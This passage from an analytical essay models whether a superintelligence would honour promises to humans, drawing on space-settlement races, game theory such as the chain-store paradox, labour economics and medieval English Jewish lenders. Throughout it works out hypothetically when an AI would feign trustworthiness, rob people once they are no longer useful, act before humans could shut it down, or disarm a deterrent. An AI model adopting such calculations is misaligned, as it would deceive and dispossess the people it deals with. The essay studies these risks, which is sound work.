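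Distant rivals probably create less pressure than neighbours. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that almost any plausible sighting of another civilisation already spreading meant that a young civilisation would get less of the universe. Higher speed limits helped the newcomer only up to a point. One reason is that light takes time to arrive, so the older civilisation has spread further than it appears to have. Ord calculates that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light has already come halfway to Earth when it first becomes visible. Taking a few farms from humans would do little to make up that head start.

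### Can settlers with other aims keep up?

In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman gave the main reply to Hanson. He imagined two civilisations that start to spread at about the same time. The "Locusts" only want to expand. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill the universe with happy lives, but they can expand like Locusts until they have claimed the most distant galaxies, then turn to what they care about.

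The only extra thing the Eudaimonians' probes need to carry is the instruction to change course later. Shulman guesses that this would add about one part in a billion to the enormous amount of data a probe would already hold, and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years. Chance differences, such as the distance between stars or a collision with a meteorite, would matter far more.

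Shulman adds that two further conditions weaken selection. Space within reach is finite, so a tiny difference in speed has limited time to build up. And computers can compare copies of their data and correct errors, so a probe's goals need not mutate as genes do. A commenter whom Shulman calls Robin, apparently Robin Hanson, agreed that this could work but said it took "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

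The reply works best for promises that fall due late. If a superintelligence promised humans a share of the stars, its colonies could wait to hand over the share until nobody was left to race. A promise that took resources at every stop would be a much greater disadvantage. In the earlier example, a colony that gave up 10% of what it built would send out 10% fewer probes, and the distance at which one probe survived would fall from 110 light-years to about 109. The superintelligence's frontier would move about 0.1% more slowly. By the far side of a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, it would be about 107 light-years behind, or roughly one hop after some 900 generations. Where the first to land keeps the star, even that small lag can mean losing a great deal.

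So the race would tend to eliminate promises that settlers had to keep during it, but would have little effect on promises they could keep afterwards. Humans would then rely on the settlers' own goals for billions of years, and would have nothing to withhold if the settlers changed their minds.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* is the premise that for anything an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, people with similar resources could do something analogous. If it holds, those who control 99% of resources now should keep about 99% of the influence later. In a race to settle space, though, copying a Locust might mean burning resources as it does, so both sides could keep their shares of a much smaller total. Copying also takes resources, and humans who depend on a superintelligence's promises would have few.

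The number of generations matters as much as how much slower strategies lose in each one. Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably travel a million light-years in a single voyage, so settlers have to stop often and selection has many chances to act. If probes could reach any star in the galaxy in one or two hops, slower strategies would have almost no time to disappear. Settlers would mostly keep the goals they set out with, including any promises those goals contained. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his full set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now, which is high for a forecast of this kind but far from certain.

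### How much would speed burn?

Near the speed of light, each further gain in speed takes far more energy. The table shows this for a craft that must stop at its destination. The craft's rest energy is the energy equivalent of its mass (E = mc²). The last column assumes the craft brakes with a rocket whose exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies within reach, compared with light | Launch energy, as a multiple of rest energy | Tonnes launched for each tonne that stops |
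|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.15 | 240 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 1.3 | 2.5 million |
| 0.99 | 97% | 6.1 | 310 billion |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 21 | 32 quadrillion |

A lone superintelligence would have no reason to push its probes as close to light speed as possible. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed would let it reach less than 3% more galaxies but take more than three times the energy per tonne, not counting the fuel for braking. Rivals might send faster probes, since the faster probe would claim every star they both wanted.

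The total energy needed could still be small. Launching a 1,000-tonne craft at 99.9% of light speed takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in about five milliseconds. Sending one to each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would take about three years of the Sun's output, if the launchers wasted nothing and the probes needed no fuel to stop. Carrying fuel to brake would add far more. At 90% of light speed, with the rocket in the table, a launch to every galaxy within reach would use about 330,000 years of the Sun's output. That is still under 0.01% of the Sun's remaining output, though probes lost on the way would raise the total. Better rockets would lower it, and Ord notes that the expansion of space slows a coasting craft without using fuel, though this reduces its range by up to half.

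If speed were the only way to compete, then, the race might burn a tiny fraction of what it won. But rivals could also send more probes, or warships to escort them. Imagine that two rivals divide a prize worth V in proportion to what each spends. If one spends a and the other b, the first ends up with

V × a/(a + b) − a.

When two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, each does best to spend V/4, so together they use up half the prize. With n equal rivals, they use up (n − 1)/n of it, or 90% if there are ten.

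This kind of contest could be especially dangerous for human property when the rivals have few resources compared with the prize. If each owned resources worth 1 and the prize were worth 1,000, each would like to spend 250, so it would spend all it had. Any small addition to its resources would then win it about 250 times that amount, so a small plot of human land that could be used for probes would be worth about 250 times as much to it as in peacetime. Trust that helped to build the probes would gain value in the same proportion, unlike trust whose benefits came only after the launch. A superintelligence could therefore honour its contracts with suppliers until the last probe was ready while still having a strong reason to rob everyone else.

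The contest model may overstate the danger, because one surviving probe is enough to claim an empty star. Once each star had a good chance of receiving a surviving probe, more spending would gain little. The model fits better if rivals have to fight over each star when they arrive.

### Borders and defences

The argument for a race assumes that nobody can own a star before reaching it. If rivals could agree on borders in advance, for example by dividing the sky into sectors, each could settle its own sector at any speed. Hanson thinks claims to empty stars would be especially hard to enforce against probes moving at a large fraction of light speed. If a probe broke the agreement at a star 100 light-years away, nobody at home would see it for a century, and any response would take at least another century to arrive.

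An agreement on borders in space would be easiest to enforce early on. Hanson argues that while the economy around the Sun is still growing or innovating quickly, a later and richer expedition can overrun anyone who leaves without permission. As growth slows, that threat fades, and once enough varied settlers are far enough away, nobody can make them return. The industrial boom would therefore be both the best time to make the agreement and the period when human land was most at risk.

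In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi lists three things that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Two rivals could, for instance, jointly build machines to enforce their treaty, but each would have to trust that the other had not tampered with them. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to hide a flaw in harmless-looking code for checking that a state had dismantled its nuclear weapons. The winning program could pass an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine weapon. Superintelligences might be better at spotting such tricks, but they would also be better at devising them.

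Strong defences could make agreements less necessary. Hanson expects even a moderately developed colony to be able to repel settlers who want to displace it, because only the attackers would have to spend resources on a long journey. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) adds a physical reason for war between galaxies. Attackers can accelerate with equipment at home but cannot count on finding anything at the other end to slow them down, so they have to carry braking fuel, which makes their craft heavier to launch. Missiles that smash into their target don't need this fuel, so destroying a distant colony may take far fewer resources than taking it over. Destruction would bring little gain to an attacker that wanted the stars, but it might be useful to one that made threats.

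A strong defence protects stars that already have an owner, but by itself it doesn't end the race for empty ones. It may make that race fiercer, because whoever arrives first can keep the star indefinitely. The race would end once the good sites were gone, though, so settlers could compete hard until then and afterwards live as they liked, as in Shulman's argument. Assadi is unsure that defence will have the advantage in the long run, and points out that even if it does, people might have to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future. In that case, defence would favour settlers patient enough to wait.

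Defences between stars would not directly protect people who shared a star with a superintelligence, because it would already be inside any defences the Solar System had. These people would benefit only if secure borders meant that the superintelligence no longer needed their land for the race.

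## What happens when the end of humans' usefulness can be foreseen?

A superintelligence with no immediate use for human land could leave it alone for a long time and still want it one day. By then its machines might do everything that people once did for it, so losing their trust would do it no harm. If people can foresee this, they have reason to doubt the promise long before that day, and in theory such doubts can prevent cooperation from the start.

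### Reasoning backwards from the last round

The economist Reinhard Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 and the rival 1. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing. Fighting the first few rivals looks sensible because it might deter the rest. A chain that fought three rivals and deterred the other 17 would earn 85, compared with 40 for sharing every market.

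In the last town, however, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share. The rival in the 19th town knows this, and that a price war there can't change what happens in the 20th, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every town back to the first, so no rival ever has reason to fear a price war. This method of solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction. An earlier version of the paper, Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), describes a "disturbing disagreement" between this result and how people would plausibly play. It also links the puzzle to the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, where the theory predicts cheating from the first round.

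A promise to humans could unravel in the same way. Suppose everyone knows that human cooperation will be worth something to a superintelligence for exactly 20 more years. In the 20th year it has no later benefits to protect, so it takes everything. People expect this, so they don't cooperate that year. The superintelligence then has nothing to protect in the 19th year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present.

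Salib and Goldstein accept that their trading scheme fails once humans have nothing to offer, and that it needs a game with no fixed number of rounds. The three-round game in their appendix still produces cooperation, but only because of the rule described earlier, that an attacker loses its earlier earnings. If both sides kept those earnings, each would attack in the last round. Expecting that, each would attack in the second round too, and by the same reasoning in the first.

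That collapse happens only if humans can strike first. Because powerless humans can't, a superintelligence would have no reason to attack before the last round if humans kept trading.

### How long would human work be worth buying?

Salib and Goldstein doubt that human usefulness has a fixed end. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Economists say that Betty has a comparative advantage, because she gives up less than Alice by doing the job. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might likewise pay people to look after its servers, if maintaining them itself meant finding fewer primes.

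Whether an AI keeps paying people depends on what it is short of. An AI short of chips can pay people in electricity, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs most, and Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". They add that a very capable AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors. It would then run short of something else, which people might or might not need.

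*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all useful work, given enough computing power (compute). The supply of compute keeps growing while the supply of people stays fixed. AI eventually takes on all the kinds of work that growth depends on, even those in which people have a comparative advantage. If only people maintained servers, for instance, the amount of maintenance would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until AI did some of it too. People could still do this work alongside AI, but they would earn only as much as the compute needed to replace them would cost.

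That wage need not be low. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI existed, because otherwise a group of workers could produce more by setting up a zone without AI and working as they used to. The proof fails if land or energy is also scarce, since the workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Even if wages hold up, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and its limit at perhaps 10⁵⁴. At the highest estimate he cites for a human brain, 8 billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of that limit.

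For a promise, the wage matters less than what the AI would lose if people stopped working. In the simplest version of the model, yearly output settles at

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from each unit of compute. People earn AH and the owners of compute earn AQ. If everybody stopped working, output would fall by AH, but so would the wage bill. A superintelligence that owned all the compute would be exactly as rich as before. L, its yearly loss, would be zero however well it had paid people.

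L is above zero only if the AI pays people less than it would cost to replace them. Alice would lose $200 if Betty quit, because Betty charges $300 for work that saves Alice $500. If other lawyers bid Betty's fee up to $500, Alice would lose nothing if she quit. Competition among AIs would therefore raise human workers' wages but weaken each AI's reason to keep its promises to them.

### A promise worth keeping for 39 years

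Human usefulness might also fade gradually. Suppose a superintelligence discounts the future at 1% a year and could seize land worth 100. Humans' trust is worth 50 a year to it at first, but this falls by 10% a year as machines take over human work. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 50/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 455, and would be worth more than the land at any discount rate below 40%.

But the superintelligence can also keep its promise for a while and break it later. By the earlier rule for postponing a theft, it gains by waiting as long as trust is worth at least 1% of the land's value each year. That stops being true when

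0.5 × e^(−0.1t) = 0.01,

which is after about 39 years. The table shows the best date for the theft at other discount rates.

| Yearly discount rate (k) | Years until it takes the land | Value today of keeping the promise for ever | Value today of keeping it until then and taking the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 250 | 260 |
| 5% | 23 | 333 | 354 |
| 1% | 39 | 455 | 516 |
| 0.1% | 62 | 495 | 588 |
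| 0.01% | 85 | 500 | 599 |

At any discount rate above zero, patience delays the theft but doesn't prevent it. Cutting the discount rate to a tenth adds only about 23 years. Slowing the decline in the value of trust helps more. A superintelligence with a 1% discount rate would wait 78 years if that value fell by 5% a year instead of 10%, and 196 years if it fell by 2%. The gap between the last two columns widens as the discount rate falls, because a more patient AI cares more about what it will own after the theft.

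### Would people withdraw first?

If people stopped all dealings with the superintelligence a year before the expected theft, it would gain nothing by waiting out that year, so it would take the land in year 38 instead of year 39. If people foresaw that too, they would stop a year earlier. The same reasoning would repeat back to the first year, and the superintelligence would never keep its promise.

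Most people wouldn't withdraw so thoroughly, because some work pays off at once. The farmer described earlier, whose irrigation costs 8 and brings in 1 a year, needs about ten harvests to recover the money at a 5% discount rate, and so would stop building irrigation about ten years before the expected theft. A labourer paid every evening risks only a day's wages by turning up and has no reason to stop early.

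Suppose half the value of trust comes from long-term investments and half from daily work, and people stop investing once they foresee the end of their usefulness. The daily work alone gives the superintelligence a reason to wait about 32 years before stealing, seven years less than if people lacked this foresight. If daily work made up only a tenth of the value, the superintelligence would wait about 16 years.

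But this assumes that labourers who keep working before the theft would stop after it. If they have no better way to live, they may go back to work the next morning, and then the superintelligence has no reason to wait for the sake of their labour. Trockel (1986) identifies the credibility of threats as the crucial point in the chain-store debate, and it is crucial here too. A threat not to invest again is easy to believe, since few people would irrigate land they expected to lose, but investment is also the first thing people give up when they see the end coming.

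The superintelligence doesn't need to know exactly how people will reason. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that players should assign a probability to every later choice in a game and reason backwards from those probabilities. After 20 years in the example, trust still brings in 6.8% of the land's value each year. With a discount rate of 1%, the superintelligence would keep waiting unless it thought people were more than about 85% likely to withdraw completely in the coming year.

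Foreseeing the end of humans' usefulness is more dangerous while people can still resist. Salib and Goldstein warn of a "Thucydides Trap", in which a power that expects a rival to overtake it attacks while it still can. They think trade avoids this trap because both sides gain from it. But if people expected to have nothing left to sell in 40 years, they would have a reason to shut down an AI while they could, and an AI that expected them to try would have a reason to act first.

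### English kings and Jewish lenders

Thompson cites the economist Yoram Barzel's work on medieval England as evidence that strong rulers treat weak subjects better when they have a stable interest in those subjects. The same history shows that this treatment can worsen when that interest shrinks.

Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, asks why anyone lent money under a king who could seize it. Jews settled in England after the Norman Conquest of 1066, and the authorities barred them from almost every business with Christians except lending. The Church forbade Christians to charge each other interest, so Jewish lenders had few competitors and usually charged about 43% a year. If the king had seized their loans, he would have collected the money once and ended the business, because the ban also kept him from lending at interest. He taxed the lenders instead, and by one estimate took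 about £3,000 a year in the late twelfth century, perhaps a seventh of his revenue.

In Barzel's account, the king's promise to leave the lenders alone held as long as the tax brought in more than he could earn by seizing their money and using it himself. If they had lent out 100, and he could earn 15 a year with that sum but collect 20 a year in tax, robbing them would cost him 5 a year.

Italian lenders, who began operating in England in 1223 and were prominent by mid-century, reduced what the king could collect from Jewish lenders. He apparently didn't tax the Italians, and borrowers who could turn to them would pay a Jewish lender less. If the tax in the example fell to 10, robbing the Jewish lenders would earn the king 5 a year. In 1239, decades before the confiscation by Edward I that North and Weingast describe, Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable property, the first in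 a series of ruinous taxes. Barzel suggests that the process took so long because the lenders were still useful while other sources of credit developed, which is also why the superintelligence in the example waits 39 years. In 1290 Edward expelled the remaining Jews, who were by then few and poor.

Koyama (2010), in *The political economy of expulsion*, puts more weight on the king's need for cash. Parliament refused Henry new taxes after 1237, while he was spending heavily on foreign wars. In the 1230s he had usually demanded around £3,000 in tax from the Jews, but he demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244. The lenders had to call in loans early or sell them cheaply to courtiers, and many went bankrupt. By 1256 so little of their wealth was left that the king had to find other money to pay a favourite he had promised a share of it.

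Both explanations fit the dates, and Barzel calls his own evidence "rather spotty". The size of the demands favours Koyama's explanation, because a king who was preserving an income until he could replace it is unlikely to have ruined his richest lenders within five years. Koyama's explanation is that Henry's need for cash made him impatient, while Barzel's is that Henry was losing his reason to be patient. The expulsion itself was not a profitable theft on either explanation. Koyama cites research showing that the king gained nothing from it directly, and Barzel thinks he was giving in to popular hostility towards Jews. Once the lenders were worth little to the king, he had no financial reason to resist that pressure.

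The lenders seem to have anticipated the danger. Garcia (2015) uses a model of this credit market to argue that fear of seizure made them call in loans early and lend less, like the farmers who stop irrigating. The nobility, who needed credit, responded by limiting what the king could gain from loans that passed to him. Magna Carta, for instance, let him collect only the principal on some of these debts. Garcia thinks the later loss of such limits probably contributed to the lenders' decline. Humans dealing with a superintelligence would have no comparably powerful group to impose limits on their behalf.

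The treaties with Native Americans that Yudkowsky and Soares cite on the *If Anyone Builds It* website were broken when the weaker side lost its power to fight, rather than its usefulness. Humans facing a superintelligence would already have lost that power.

### Can cooperation survive a foreseeable end?

Backward induction needs a last round that everyone can identify, so it fails when the end is uncertain. In Restrepo's model, how well people could predict when the end will come depends on what is holding automation back. If compute is scarce, machines take over work gradually and wages change smoothly. If suitable methods are missing, a worker's wage drops suddenly when AI masters the last task the worker can do.

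Suppose trust is worth 5 a year, the land is worth 100, and each year there is a 5% chance that a breakthrough makes people useless. If a superintelligence had to take the land now or never, it would take it, because with this risk and a discount rate of 1%, trust would be worth only 83 to it. But it can wait, since the land will still be there after the breakthrough. Each year of waiting brings in 5 from trust and loses about 1 from taking the land later. So it keeps its promise until the breakthrough, for 20 years on average, and then breaks it. Uncertainty about the date keeps the promise from unravelling early but doesn't protect people after the breakthrough. A superintelligence might also foresee the breakthrough long before people did, and they would then trust it until it took the land.

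People may also be unsure what kind of agent they are dealing with. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt of this kind can sustain cooperation for most of a game with a known end. If there is a slight chance that a player cooperates by nature, a selfish player gains by imitating that behaviour, because its first betrayal would reveal that it is selfish.

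Suppose people, like the farmer deciding whether to irrigate, rely on a superintelligence only if they think it at least 40% likely to keep its word. In the last round, only an AI that is honest by nature would keep its word, so people must think it at least 40% likely that the AI is honest. One round earlier, a dishonest AI will sometimes keep its word to protect its reputation, so people need less confidence that the AI is honest. They need to think this only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, likely, and with n rounds left the requirement is 0.4ⁿ. People who risked everything they owned might demand 90% confidence instead of 40%.

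| Chance at the start that the AI is honest by nature | Rounds in which a dishonest AI might cheat, if people need 40% confidence | The same, if people need 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | the last 5 | the last 38 |
| 1 in 1,000 | the last 8 | the last 66 |
| 1 in a million | the last 16 | the last 132 |

These figures are the same whether the game lasts 200 rounds or 2,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would be honourable, but a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to protect most of a long game. A dishonest AI would still cheat before the end, and it would cheat earlier than the table shows if the benefits of trust had shrunk too far to be worth waiting for. The doubt about its honesty must also be real. An AI whose code other AIs could read might pass as honest among humans but not among those AIs.

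Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation can also survive if the last round has more than one stable outcome. Suppose that in the final year two AIs can either share a power grid, which gives each of them 10, or run separate grids, which gives each of them 4. Neither AI gains by abandoning either arrangement on its own. They could therefore agree to share if both have kept their promises to humans until then, and otherwise to run separate grids. An AI that robbed humans a year before the end would then lose 6, so it would refrain from a theft worth 5, though nothing would stop it from stealing in the final year.

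Humans couldn't set up such a threat alone, because a superintelligence that no longer needs them gains by taking their property no matter what they do. Salib and Goldstein mention one possible exception, a "dead hand" that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it seized power. The device would deter an AI even after people had nothing left to sell, but a superintelligence might find and disarm it.

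In experiments, people cooperate far more than backward induction predicts. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments on the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, and ran new ones lasting four or eight rounds. How often players cooperated at first depended on the payoffs and the length of the game, although backward induction predicts cheating from the first round in every case. With practice, players settled on cooperating until a certain round and cheating after it. As they played more games, that round gradually moved earlier, which is the direction Selten's reasoning predicts.

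Without such practice, people dealing with a superintelligence might well go on investing long after they should stop in theory. In the example of gradual decline, that would give them nearly the full 39 years, but they would also have more to lose when the superintelligence stole from them. A superintelligence might be able to simulate the ending many times beforehand to estimate when people would begin to withdraw and how long it could safely wait before stealing.
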